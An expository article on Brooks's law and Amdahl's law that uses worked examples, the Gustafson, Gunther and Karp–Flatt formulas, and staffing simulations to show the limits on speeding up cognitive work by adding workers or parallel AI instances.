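# Brooks's law and Amdahl's law as limits on adding workers to cognitive tasks

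## What the two laws say

Brooks's law, which comes from software project management, is that adding people to a late project makes it finish later. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, is that the part of a task that must run in sequence caps the speedup that any number of processors can give. Speedup is the time one worker needs for a task divided by the time N workers need for the same task. Both laws are now relevant to artificial intelligence because a company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it, called instances, at once. The laws give reasons to doubt that a thousand instances could do in one day what takes one instance a thousand days.

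### Brooks and OS/360

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, and in 1964 he took charge of their operating system, OS/360. He left for the University of North Carolina a year later and began to work out what had gone wrong. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) admits that the software was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and he puts the total effort from 1963 through 1966 at about 5,000 man-years.

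Brooks regretted one decision in particular, about who should write the external specifications, the full description of what a user of the system would see. The architecture manager had ten good men and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The control program manager had 150 men, who would otherwise sit idle, and he promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late with worse specifications, and he estimates that the muddled design added a year to debugging. If the architecture manager's forecast was accurate, which was never tested, using fifteen times as many people saved no time.

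### Why men and months do not trade

Managers estimated work in man-months, a unit which implies that twelve people can do in one month what one person does in twelve. Brooks argues that cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without needing to talk to each other, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton. Pregnancy is the opposite extreme, since it takes nine months however many women the manager assigns. Much software work is close to that extreme because debugging is sequential. A task's critical path is its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, and hiring does not shorten it.

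Even when people can divide a task, adding workers creates two kinds of extra work. One is training. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Experienced workers also have to spend time teaching them. The book's notes include an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can absorb about 30 percent more people a year before the growth strains its informal structure.

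The other burden is communication. Each of n people can pair with n − 1 others, and halving the product counts each pair once, so a team contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Five people make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Brooks says the formula measures communication effort only if each part of the task must be coordinated separately with every other part. OS/360 came close to meeting this condition. Every programmer received a copy of the project workbook, which was about five feet thick within six months, and had to file daily changes averaging some 150 pages.

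The pair count has become the popular explanation of the law. In a glossary of hackers' slang, the entry for *Brooks's Law* compares a gain proportional to N with coordination work proportional to N². Brooks's own example doesn't use the pair count. Three men have four months for a job of 12 man-months, with a milestone due each month, and they reach the first milestone a month late. If the manager misjudged only that first part, 9 man-months of work remain with two months to go, so he adds two men. One of the original three spends the next month training them while the other two keep working. That leaves 7 man-months of work for five trained people to do in the last month.

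Training alone does not account for Brooks's law in this example. Five people would finish the remaining 7 man-months of work in 1.4 months, or 4.4 months after the start, whereas the original three would finish five months after the start. Brooks adds two further losses but gives no figures for them. Redividing the job from three parts into five wastes some finished work, and system testing takes longer. These losses would have to total 3 man-months for the larger team to finish as late as the smaller one, which is all that Brooks claims in this case.

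Brooks claims that adding workers delays the finish when a manager decides that the whole schedule was too optimistic, finds 18 man-months remaining, and adds six men to the original three. He leaves the calculation to the reader, and it does not readily support him. If all three veterans spend a month only teaching, and the newcomers then work as well as they do, the nine finish at month five, whereas the original three alone would have finished at month eight. For the nine to finish later than that, redividing the work, extra testing and communication among 36 pairs would have to take more than 27 man-months, which is more than the entire job. The claim therefore depends heavily on costs that the chapter names but does not measure.

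Brooks knew he was overstating his law, which he introduced with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously": "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1995) called it intentionally simplistic and discussed two attempts to model it. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick had concluded that adding people always makes a late project more expensive but does not always delay it. Stutzke had tested his model on a real project that slipped, doubled its staff and still met the original date. Brooks welcomed both studies but objected that neither included the work of redividing the tasks. He kept his sentence as "the best zeroth-order approximation to the truth", a warning to managers whose instinct is to hire and a much weaker claim than a law.

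### The surgical team

Brooks saw that a small team would reduce the communication problem but would be too slow for a project the size of OS/360, which took 5,000 man-years. He imagined ten people building it, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and assumed another sevenfold gain from reduced communication. They would still have needed about ten years.

As a solution, Brooks recommended a proposal by Harlan Mills of IBM to organize programmers like a surgical team. One person, the surgeon, specifies, designs, writes and tests the program. A copilot knows all the code, debates the design with the surgeon and can take over if the surgeon becomes unavailable. Eight others support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a records clerk, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. The surgeon alone settles disagreements. A project of 200 people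 then has to coordinate the ideas of only 20 surgeons, who form 190 pairs, whereas 200 equals would form 19,900.

The pair count describes a team with no organization, and Brooks says the purpose of organization is to reduce that number. His only evidence for this particular form of organization was one small-scale test, which had very good results. In 1975 he dismissed another way to reduce communication, David Parnas's idea that programmers work best when they cannot see inside each other's parts of a program. By 1995 Brooks conceded that Parnas had been right.

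### Amdahl's argument against many processors

Gene Amdahl, who designed the System/360, made his argument in 1967, eight years before Brooks published his. In the conference paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, he argued against "prophets" who had been saying for a decade that the single computer had reached its limits and that progress now required joining many computers together.

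Amdahl began with housekeeping, the instructions a computer executes to manage data. Housekeeping had made up about 40 percent of executed instructions for some ten years, and it appeared to be sequential. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that even if the rest of the work took no time, the whole could run only five to seven times faster. For example, if 20 of every 100 units of work must run in sequence, the whole job takes at least as long as one processor needs for those 20, so the speedup cannot exceed five however many processors are added. He thought effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

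Amdahl also estimated the coordination overhead, the work and waiting that sharing a task creates, for two processors with a shared memory. They would take about 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the switching between them, and deliver about 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes need the same memory at once. The second processor would still help, but he thought the money would be better spent on a single larger machine.

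Amdahl (1967) contains no equation, as the editors of a 2007 reprint note. The formula now named after him gives the speedup from the serial fraction, which is the share of the work that workers cannot divide. In HPCwire's tribute *Gene Amdahl* (2015), a colleague recalls that Amdahl showed the formula on his slides during the talk, while debating Daniel Slotnick. Slotnick was defending the ILLIAC IV, a machine designed for 256 processors that all followed a single stream of instructions. Amdahl estimated from his own System/360 that the operating system would take 25 to 45 percent of the machine's cycles, so 64 processors would yield a speedup of only two to four. Willis Ware called the formula "Amdahl's law" in a RAND report three years after the talk.

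According to the same colleague, Amdahl regretted his reputation as an enemy of parallel computing. He had never meant his argument to apply to machines whose processors have their own memories and follow their own instructions, and in later life he supported them. A team of people resembles those machines more than it resembles the ILLIAC IV. The arithmetic holds for any fixed task with a serial part, but his estimate of that part's size came from one kind of computer in the 1960s and can't be assumed to hold for other work.

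### Four claims that people confuse

People who invoke the two laws tend to conflate four claims: that speedup has a limit, that output per worker falls, that an additional worker reduces total output, and that adding workers delays the project. Each claim depends on different facts.

Amdahl's law sets an upper limit on how much adding workers can speed up a task. If 10 hours of a 100-hour task must run in sequence, and the other 90 divide perfectly among workers who are present from the start and need no training, the task will still take more than 10 hours however many workers share it.

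| Workers | Hours to finish | Speedup | Output per head (one worker = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| 90 | 11 | 9.1 | 0.10 |
| 900 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 0.011 |

The speedup never reaches ten. Output per head, which is total output divided by team size, also falls. Any ceiling on total output will eventually make output per head fall, but it can fall without a ceiling too. If a team's output grew as the square root of its size, 100 people would produce ten times as much as one person, or a tenth as much per head, and total output could still grow without limit as the team grew.

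Marginal output is the change in total output when one worker joins. In the 100-hour task it is always positive: an eleventh worker cuts the time from 19 hours to 18.2, and a 901st still saves a fraction of a second. The ceiling and the fall in output per worker both apply to this task, but adding a worker never delays the finish. If extra workers cost almost nothing, these two limits are a reason to expect little from another worker, but not a reason to refuse the help.

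A new worker can lower total output only by reducing what the others produce. Suppose people work 40 hours a week and every pair must spend one of those hours talking. Twenty people then have 21 hours each for the task, or 420 in total. Thirty people have 11 hours each, or 330 in total, so adding ten people reduces the time spent on the task by 90 hours a week.

Adding workers can delay a project even if they would help in the long run, because they must first be trained. Suppose four people have 12 person-months of work left, enough for three months. Two newcomers join, and each spends two months learning full-time from a different member of the team. The other two members finish 4 person-months of work in that time. All six then share the remaining 8, and the project ends after three and a third months instead of three. With 24 person-months left, the same two newcomers would have shortened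 the remaining time from six months to five and a third. Brooks's law is the claim that adding workers to a late project makes it later, and whether that is true depends on how much work is left when they join.

### Latency and throughput

All four examples concern a single task, but much work consists of many separate tasks. Latency is the time it takes to finish one task, and throughput is the number of tasks finished per unit of time. If one person needs ten days to write a report, ten people each writing a separate report finish all ten on the tenth day. Throughput rises tenfold, from one report every ten days to an average of one a day, but latency is still ten days.

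The ten people could instead all work on one report. If one person must do the outline and final edit, which take two of the ten days, and the other eight days of work divide perfectly among the team, the report is ready after 2.8 days. Latency falls by almost three-quarters. If the team keeps working this way, throughput is about one report every three days, roughly a third of what the same people achieve working separately.

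Amdahl's law limits how much faster extra workers can finish a given task. In a caption to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel points out that the argument assumes a problem of fixed size, and that the sequential part and the coordination can shrink to a negligible share of the work when the problem grows with the machine. Ten writers working on ten unrelated reports share no serial step and don't need to keep each other informed, so neither law limits them. A larger staff can therefore help a client who has more reports to commission, but it does much less for one who is waiting for a single report.

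## The mathematics of serial work and coordination

### Amdahl's formula

Let the time one worker needs for a task be 1, and let s be the serial fraction. A team of N workers still takes s for the serial part. If the team splits the other 1 − s evenly, that part takes (1 − s)/N. Dividing 1 by the team's total time gives

speedup = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. If 5 percent of a task is serial, 16 workers finish it about 9.1 times as fast as one worker, 1,000 workers finish it about 19.6 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish it 20 times as fast. Each additional worker adds less speed than the one before. Nineteen workers reach a speedup of 10, half the limit, and all further workers together add less than 10 more.

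With a large workforce, the speedup depends heavily on small differences in s. A team of 1,024 reaches a speedup of 91 if 1 percent of the work is serial and 48 if 2 percent is. Probably no one could estimate the serial share of a research project to within one percentage point, so the formula forecasts poorly for large teams even when its assumptions hold.

Amdahl's law makes the strong assumptions that the amount of work stays the same however many people there are, that the divisible part splits evenly, that sharing it takes no extra time, and that everyone else waits while one worker does the serial part.

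### Gustafson's reply

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories challenged the assumption that the amount of work is fixed. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs calculated stresses in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid flow, and he put their serial share at 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200 for those shares.

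Gustafson explained that people outside academic research rarely buy a larger machine to run the same problem faster. Instead, they use a finer grid or simulate more time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. In his programs, almost all of the extra work could be divided among processors, while loading the program and other serial tasks took about as long as before.

Suppose, then, that a team of N workers takes time 1 for the enlarged task and spends a share s of that time on serial work. One worker would need s for the serial work and N(1 − s) for the rest. The ratio of the two times, which Gustafson called scaled speedup, is

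scaled speedup = s + N(1 − s) = N − s(N − 1).

For s = 0.05 and 100 workers it is about 95, whereas Amdahl's formula gives 16.8.

The formulas seem to conflict only because s is a share of one worker's time in Amdahl's and a share of the team's time in Gustafson's. If 100 workers take 100 hours to do a job and 5 of those hours are serial, one worker would need 5 + 9,500 = 9,505 hours. The serial work is about 0.05 percent of that, and with this share Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 95. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, Shi (1996) concluded that the two laws are identical and that the long argument between their supporters rested on a misunderstanding. Gustafson's own percentages fit his speedups only as shares of the parallel machine's time. Converted to shares of one processor's time, they would be between four and eight millionths.

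Amdahl's formula gives how much sooner N workers can finish a given task, and Gustafson's gives how much more work they can do in the time available.

Gustafson's reply fails if the serial part grows along with the task. If a report a hundred times as long also needs a final edit a hundred times as long, the serial share of one worker's time stays the same, and so does Amdahl's ceiling. Doing much more work also can't be assumed to mean solving a much larger problem. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a 1988 NASA report, distinguishes between the two because in many scientific calculations the work grows faster than the problem. If the work grows with the cube of the problem's size, a thousand times the work handles a problem only ten times as large.

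### Tasks as graphs of steps

Amdahl's formula splits a task into two parts, but most tasks have many steps, some of which need the results of others. Computer scientists draw such a task as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to those that need its result. If each step takes one unit of time, the total work W is the number of steps, and S is the number of steps on the critical path.

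N workers complete at most N steps per unit of time, so a task of W steps takes them at least W/N units. They can't do the steps of a chain simultaneously, so a task whose longest chain has S steps takes at least S units. Chen (2025), in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, a lecture at MIT, calls these limits the work law and the span law. The task takes at least the larger of the two times, so the speedup can't exceed N or W/S. In the lecture's example, a task has 18 steps and its longest chain has 9, so no team can do it more than twice as fast as one worker.

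A team can always get fairly close to these limits by following a simple rule, which is that no worker stays idle while a step is ready to start. Schedules that follow this rule are called greedy, and they take at most

(W − S)/N + S

units of time. To see why, sort the units of time into those in which all N workers are busy and those in which someone is idle. When someone is idle, the team must be working on every step that is ready. These include the first step of each of the longest chains that remain, so the longest remaining chain gets one step shorter. That can happen at most S times. Suppose it happens I times. The team completes at least one step in each of those units, which leaves at most W − I steps for the busy units, at N steps per unit. The total time is therefore at most (W − I)/N + I. This is largest when I = S, which gives the bound.

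The Australian mathematician Richard Brent proved the same bound for a team that works through the graph level by level. *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (Brent, 1974) uses it only as a lemma for a result about redesigning calculations. The version that covers every greedy schedule is an exercise in MIT's *Homework 5*.

If s is S/W, the critical path's share of the total work, then dividing the bound by W gives s + (1 − s)/N, which is exactly Amdahl's time. When coordination takes no time, any greedy team will therefore finish at least that quickly. The speedup cannot exceed N or 1/s, whichever is smaller. For s = 0.05, Amdahl's speedup and this upper limit compare as follows.

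| Workers | Guaranteed speedup (Amdahl's formula) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 20 |

A team can exceed the speedup Amdahl's formula predicts by doing other work while the critical path advances. Suppose a task has ten one-unit steps that form a chain and ten more that depend on nothing. One worker needs 20 units of time. If one of two workers follows the chain while the other does the independent steps, both finish after 10 units, a speedup of 2. Half the work lies on the critical path, so Amdahl's formula gives 15 units and a speedup of 1.33. The two workers would take 15 units if they spent the first 5 on the independent steps and then had only the chain left. This schedule is inefficient but still greedy, because the second worker is idle only when no step is ready.

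Amdahl's formula is a ceiling on speedup when the serial steps stop all other work, as when nobody can write before the outline exists and the editor needs every chapter before starting. If other work can continue during those steps, the order of the steps matters, especially for teams of moderate size. In the table, good planning could almost double the speedup of 20 workers but add only 2 percent to that of 1,000. Chen proves that a greedy schedule never takes more than twice as long as the best possible one.

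The same bound means that a team's speedup and the share of time its workers are busy cannot both be very low. *Speedup versus efficiency in parallel systems* (Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska, 1989) showed this for parallel processors. With s = 0.05, a team of 20 is guaranteed just over half the maximum speedup, with its workers busy just over half the time. A team of 1,000 gets almost the maximum speedup, but its workers are busy only 2 percent of the time.

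Even without training or meetings, an extra worker can delay the finish. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, analysed cases in which adding processors lengthens the time for a fixed set of tasks. WordDisk's *List scheduling* has an example with one job of 3 hours, three of 2 hours, four of 4 hours and one of 9 hours. Free workers always take the next available job in that order. The 4-hour jobs have to wait for the 2-hour jobs, and the 9-hour job has to wait for the 3-hour job. With three workers, the last 2-hour job ends at hour 4. The worker who finishes the 3-hour job at hour 3 therefore starts the 9-hour job, the only one available, and all the work ends at hour 12. With four workers, the 2-hour jobs end at hour 2, so the 4-hour jobs become available before the 9-hour job. The workers take all the 4-hour jobs first, nobody starts the 9-hour job until hour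 6, and the work ends at hour 15.

The rule for choosing jobs causes all of this delay. A manager who assigned someone to the 9-hour job at hour 3 would still finish at hour 12 with four workers. The example is therefore not a reason to turn away help, but it shows that adding workers can delay the work when nobody has identified the critical path.

The greedy guarantee assumes that any worker can take up any step immediately. Princeton University's *parallel schedules* cautions that no real scheduler is perfectly greedy, because allocating a task always takes some effort. Brent also explicitly ignored the time processors spend communicating. These are large omissions for people, who specialize and have to explain things to each other.

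### Adding the cost of coordination

Neil Gunther, who analyses the performance of computer systems, added such costs to Amdahl's formula. His account starts with a model of waiting in Gunther (2008), *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, where a group of machines run until they break down and a single repairman fixes them one at a time.

Writers who share an editor have the same problem. Suppose each chapter takes a writer 19 hours and then one hour with the editor, so editing is 5 percent of the total. If ten writers finish together and all wait until the editor has dealt with all ten chapters before starting another, each round takes 29 hours. One writer would need 200 hours for those ten chapters, so the speedup is 6.9, which matches Amdahl's formula for s = 0.05. If the writers finish far enough apart that nobody waits, ten writers produce ten times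 as much as one. The editor's capacity still limits the speedup to 20, however many writers there are.

Gunther therefore treats Amdahl's law as the worst case of queueing and notes that staggering requests can "defeat" it. This agrees with the result for graphs of steps, where Amdahl's formula also gave a worst-case guarantee that better timing could improve on.

His Universal Scalability Law keeps this worst case, writing α for the serial fraction, and adds the cost of keeping everyone's information consistent. Let β be the time a worker spends dealing with each of N − 1 colleagues, as a fraction of the time one worker would need for the whole task. The team's time is then

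α + (1 − α)/N + β(N − 1),

and dividing 1 by this gives the law in the form that Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, use:

speedup = N/(1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1)).

When β is zero, this is Amdahl's formula. When β is positive, the speedup rises to a peak at √((1 − α)/β) workers and then falls. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the peak is near 31 workers, with a speedup of about 9. At 100 workers the speedup is about 6.3.

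In a task that would take one worker 1,000 hours, these values mean 50 serial hours and one hour of coordination per colleague. A team of 31 would take about 111 hours, with 50 for the serial work, about 31 for the divided work and 30 for coordination. Increasing the team to 100 saves each worker about 21 hours of divided work but adds 69 hours of coordination, so the total rises to about 159 hours. A team of 950 would take as long as one person working alone.

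Faster communication raises the number of workers at which the speedup peaks, but only by the square root of the improvement. If each exchange in the same example took a hundredth of the time, the peak would move to about 308 workers, ten times as many as before. The speedup there would be 17.8, close to the ceiling of 20 set by the serial work.

Gunther reports that computers commonly slow down in this way when many processors update the same data, as in an online reservation system. Parallel text search has neither kind of delay, since the processors only read. He likens the pairwise term to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors, but offers no measurements of people. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), which applies the formula to groups of robots as well as computers, observes that almost nobody except Gunther had analysed what happens past the peak.

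The name "universal" is broader than the mathematics justifies. Gunther's proof concerns formulas in which N is divided by a polynomial, and the simplest of these that can have a peak has an N² term. Coordination need not follow such a formula. In a hierarchy where each manager has a fixed number of subordinates, the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the team's size. If each worker's coordination time also grows logarithmically, so that 0.001 times the natural logarithm of N replaces β(N − 1), the peak moves from 31 workers to 950.

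| Workers | No coordination cost | Hierarchy | Every pair coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| 950 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 1.0 |

The hierarchy column is only an illustration and omits the errors and delays that occur when messages pass through several people. But for large teams, the pattern of communication makes an enormous difference. The N² term, like Brooks's pair count, applies only when everyone has to deal with everyone else.

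Under Gunther's law, adding workers to a team that is past its peak size reduces the work it completes per hour. This makes the law the nearest formal counterpart of Brooks's claim, but it leaves out training time because it assumes that every worker is present and fully trained from the start. Training delays a project only when too little work remains to make up for the time it takes, whereas a team past the peak is slower however much work remains. Hiring can also delay a team that is well below the peak, because new workers need training. The formula also assumes that everyone on the team takes part, but a manager with 100 people available and a peak at 31 can leave 69 of them out.

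### Estimating the serial fraction from measured speedups

To use any of these formulas, one needs a value for the serial fraction. Karp and Flatt (1990), in *Measuring parallel processor performance*, proposed working backwards from the speedup that a team actually achieves. Amdahl's formula implies that 1/speedup = s + (1 − s)/N, and solving for s gives

s = (1/speedup − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N).

If 16 workers finish a task 9.14 times as fast as one worker, 1/speedup is 0.1094 and 1/N is 0.0625. The serial fraction s is the difference between them, 0.0469, divided by 1 − 1/N, 0.9375, which gives 0.05. Karp and Flatt demonstrated their metric on results from Linpack, a standard computer benchmark, and from the winners of the Gordon Bell Award for parallel computing.

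The metric is more useful when calculated for several team sizes. If Amdahl's assumptions hold, s is the same for each. If s rises with the number of workers, the usual diagnosis is growing overhead. Under Gunther's law, s rises linearly, because putting the law's speedup into the Karp–Flatt formula gives s = α + βN. In the example with a peak at 31 workers, the apparent serial fraction is 0.06 for ten workers, 0.081 for 31 and 0.15 for 100. A straight line through these points has a slope of β = 0.001 and an intercept of α = 0.05.

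However, the diagnosis can be wrong when serial and parallel work overlap. In the task with a chain of ten steps and ten independent ones, two workers achieve a speedup of 2, so the formula gives a serial fraction of zero even though half of the work is a chain. Four workers still need 10 units, and the formula then gives 0.33, rising to 0.44 with ten workers. The estimate approaches 0.5 as workers are added, although they spend no time on coordination. A test on a few workers can therefore miss a long critical path, and a rising estimate does not prove that a team is losing time to coordination.

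The metric also needs a fair single-worker time. If four workers finish five times as fast as one, the formula gives a negative serial fraction, which makes no sense. *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) treats such better-than-linear speedups as a sign of the wrong baseline, because the single processor was working inefficiently and the comparison overstates the gain from adding processors. With people or language-model agents, the baseline is harder to set. One worker may lack a skill that someone else on the team has, or may produce work of different quality from the team's, in which case a ratio of times means little.

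### Redesigning the steps

A serial fraction, however accurately measured, describes only one way of doing a task. A worker who adds 1,000 numbers by keeping a running total performs 999 additions, each of which needs the previous total, so the serial fraction is 1 and extra workers don't help. A team can instead add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. The team still performs 999 additions, but in ten rounds, so the critical path falls from 999 steps to 10.

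Addition is an easy case because the order doesn't matter. Brent showed that any arithmetic expression built from additions, multiplications and divisions can also be rewritten for parallel evaluation, however deeply its brackets are nested. If the expression contains n variables and constants, N processors can evaluate the rewritten version in at most 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/N steps. In the worst case, an expression with 1,000 variables is originally a chain of 999 operations that must be done one after another. After Brent's rewriting, 1,000 processors can evaluate it in at most about 50 steps, a twentyfold speedup.

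The rewritten version can require ten times as many operations as the original, so with only ten processors the bound is slightly worse than the time one processor would take to work through the chain. If the calculation involves division, rewriting it can also magnify rounding errors, and Brent left open whether this is always avoidable. Even with unlimited processors, combining n numbers two at a time takes at least log₂ n rounds, and some other problems may be inherently sequential.

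Teams doing cognitive work can similarly do extra work to finish sooner. Suppose a committee needs 10 days to choose between two designs, and building either one takes a single worker 20 days. If the builder waits for the decision, the product is ready after 30 days, and the whole plan is serial. If two workers start at once, one on each design, the product is ready after 20 days and the team throws one version away. Someone who measured the serial fraction of the original plan would have concluded that a second builder couldn't help.

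A lower serial fraction does not always mean that a job finishes sooner. A report with 2 days of serial work and 8 days of divisible work has a serial fraction of 0.2 and a maximum speedup of 5. If the team doubles the divisible work by adding checks, the serial fraction falls to 0.11 and the maximum speedup rises to 9, but the report still takes at least 2 days. Both figures change only because one worker would now need 18 days instead of 10. A fair assessment of a redesign compares finishing times for the same result and bases the single-worker time on the best plan for one worker.

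Both calculations assume that somebody can draw the graph before the work begins. Programmers looking for a fault often don't know what to examine next until they see the result of the last test. More workers can follow several possibilities at once, but how much time this saves depends on whether the right one is among them.

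## Simulations of adding people to a late project

The speedup formulas describe teams whose members are present and trained from the first day. Testing whether hiring delays a project already under way requires tracking the work week by week after the newcomers arrive.

### The break-even point

Suppose six people each finish one unit of work a week, and their manager adds three newcomers. For three weeks, the newcomers produce nothing and together take up the time of one and a half veterans. After that, all nine work at 90 percent efficiency, because a larger team spends more time on coordination.

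During the three weeks of training, the team finishes 4.5 units a week instead of 6, and afterward 8.1 a week. If 24 units of work remain when the newcomers arrive, the team of nine needs 4.3 weeks, whereas the original six would have needed 4. If 60 units remain, the nine need 8.7 weeks, whereas the six would have needed 10.

At the end of the training the larger team is 4.5 units behind where the six would have been. It then gains 2.1 units a week on them and catches up a little over two weeks later, 5.1 weeks after the newcomers arrived. Hiring therefore delays this project if the six could finish the remaining work in less than 5.1 weeks, which means if fewer than about 31 units are left. In general,

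break-even time = training time × (1 + weekly output lost during training / weekly output gained afterwards).

The table shows how the break-even time moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Break-even time (weeks) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| Training lasts six weeks | 10.3 |
| Training takes up three veterans' time | 7.3 |
| Training takes up no veterans' time | 3.0 |
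| The nine work at 100 percent efficiency | 4.5 |
| The nine work at 80 percent efficiency | 6.8 |
| The nine work at 70 percent efficiency | 18 |

Doubling the training time doubles the break-even time. Perfect coordination would shorten it by only about half a week, but the break-even time rises sharply as efficiency falls toward two-thirds. At two-thirds, nine people produce no more than six did, so the team never makes up the time it spent on training.

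The delay comes from the assumption that newcomers produce less during training than their teachers lose. If each newcomer produced half a unit a week while learning, the three newcomers would exactly replace the lost output, and hiring them could not delay the project. If they needed no training, the team of nine would be ahead from the first day.

Hiring increases the total labor in all of these cases. With 60 units left, the larger team finishes sooner but uses 79 person-weeks instead of 60. The increase follows from the assumptions, because nobody on the larger team produces more than one unit a week and most produce less.

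### Stocks, flows and feedback

The manager in this example hires once, for no stated reason. Real managers hire because they are behind schedule, and hiring then changes how far behind they are. Researchers study such loops with system dynamics, a simulation method that grew out of Jay Forrester's work at MIT. *Sociology in Software Engineering* (Caulfield, Kohli and Maj, 2004) describes a stock as something that accumulates, such as unfinished work or experienced staff, and a flow as the rate at which a stock fills or drains. Feedback occurs when a change in a stock alters the flows that feed it.

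The simulation advances the project in small time steps. At each step, it adds newly discovered tasks to the backlog and subtracts those the team has finished or dropped. It updates the number of staff in the same way, from arrivals, departures and the rate at which newcomers become experienced.

Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1988), in *On the portability of quantitative software estimation models*, describe the best-known model for simulating the addition of people to a late project. They built it from 27 interviews with software managers in five organizations and from published findings. Its four linked parts cover staff, software production, progress measurement, and planning.

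When a simulated manager decides to hire, people arrive after a delay, 40 working days in one example. Newcomers then need another 80 days to become fully productive, a process researchers call assimilation. The model also includes the two kinds of extra work that Brooks named, teaching and communication. Errors that reviewers miss turn up later in testing, where they create more work.

The manager's reaction to the schedule closes the loop. Dividing the remaining work by the remaining time gives the number of people needed to finish on schedule. How far the manager moves towards that number depends on a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

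workforce sought = w × workforce needed + (1 − w) × current workforce.

A manager with eight people who needs twelve will seek twelve if w is 1. If w is 0.5, the manager will seek ten and postpone the deadline to cover the rest. Managers become less willing to hire as the end of the project approaches, so w falls. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick based the curve for w on practice at a large American minicomputer maker. With the delays above, w stays at 1 until 180 working days remain and reaches 0 when 36 remain.

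Hiring lowers output per head at first, so the project falls further behind. Later the newcomers produce more and the pressure eases. A manager who mistakes the early slowdown for a shortage of staff may hire again and end up with too many people.

In *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)*, Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif (1992) describe a related model from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They assume that people normally spend 60 percent of their working time on the project. Under schedule pressure, people use some of the other 40 percent for the project too, but they make more errors. A late team can therefore speed up for a while without hiring anyone, though the errors may create more work later.

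### Three hiring policies

Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated a hypothetical project of 64,000 instructions under three staffing policies. In the base case, the manager followed the minicomputer company's curve. Under the second policy, the manager set the team's size at the start and then only replaced people who left. The third policy came from a growing consulting firm, which kept hiring until much later than the minicomputer company because it always had other work for the new staff. Under this policy, the manager became reluctant to hire only when 60 working days remained.

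| Policy | Man-days | Days to finish | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed team | 3,559 | 488 | 7.3 |
| Base case | 3,795 | 430 | 8.8 |
| Late hiring | 4,322 | 373 | 11.6 |

The most aggressive policy produced the earliest finish and the highest cost. Each day saved took about 4 extra man-days when going from the fixed team to the base case, and about 9 when going from the base case to late hiring. This fits the conclusion Brooks cited them for in 1995, that late hiring always makes a project more expensive but doesn't always delay it.

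These runs compare policies that apply throughout a project, so they don't isolate the effect of the last people to join. The consulting firm's policy could have saved time overall even if its final few hires delayed the finish slightly.

Another pair of runs separates the effects of training and communication. When people gave the project only half their time, the manager needed twice as many people, and total effort rose by 22 percent, from 3,795 to 4,641 man-days. About nine-tenths of the increase came from communication and one-tenth from training. Team size therefore mattered far more than training in this model, although a policy of adding many people late would raise training's share.

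*The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) applied the model, previously run on an imaginary project, to a real one. Abdel-Hamid simulated the project's staffing and then changed it to test how far men and months were interchangeable there. He and Madnick cite this study as evidence that the model accurately reproduces a real project's behaviour. Such a match makes the model more credible but does not prove that its forecasts for other staffing decisions are right. A single project also could not establish that late hiring always raises cost, although it could refute the claim that late hiring always causes delay.

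Even when a team isn't growing, people who leave have to be replaced, and their replacements have to learn the project. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) reports simulations in which the rates at which staff leave, arrive and become productive can raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. These are upper values from the simulations, not estimates of the typical effect.

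### How communication costs decide the result

Lin and colleagues multiply each person's output by 1.03e^(−0.02S), where S is the number of staff. They derived this factor from interviews and published data. A person in a team of 10 keeps about 84 percent of full output, and a person in a team of 50 keeps 38 percent. Adding fully trained people still raises the team's total output until it has 50 members, who together produce as much as 19 people would if they lost nothing to communication.

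A teaching exercise, McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development Processes*, uses a much harsher formula. In a team of N people, each person loses a share of their output equal to 0.01N². Each person therefore loses 9 percent in a team of three and 64 percent in a team of eight, and a team of ten produces nothing. Total output peaks at about six people. The instructions describe the formula as naive.

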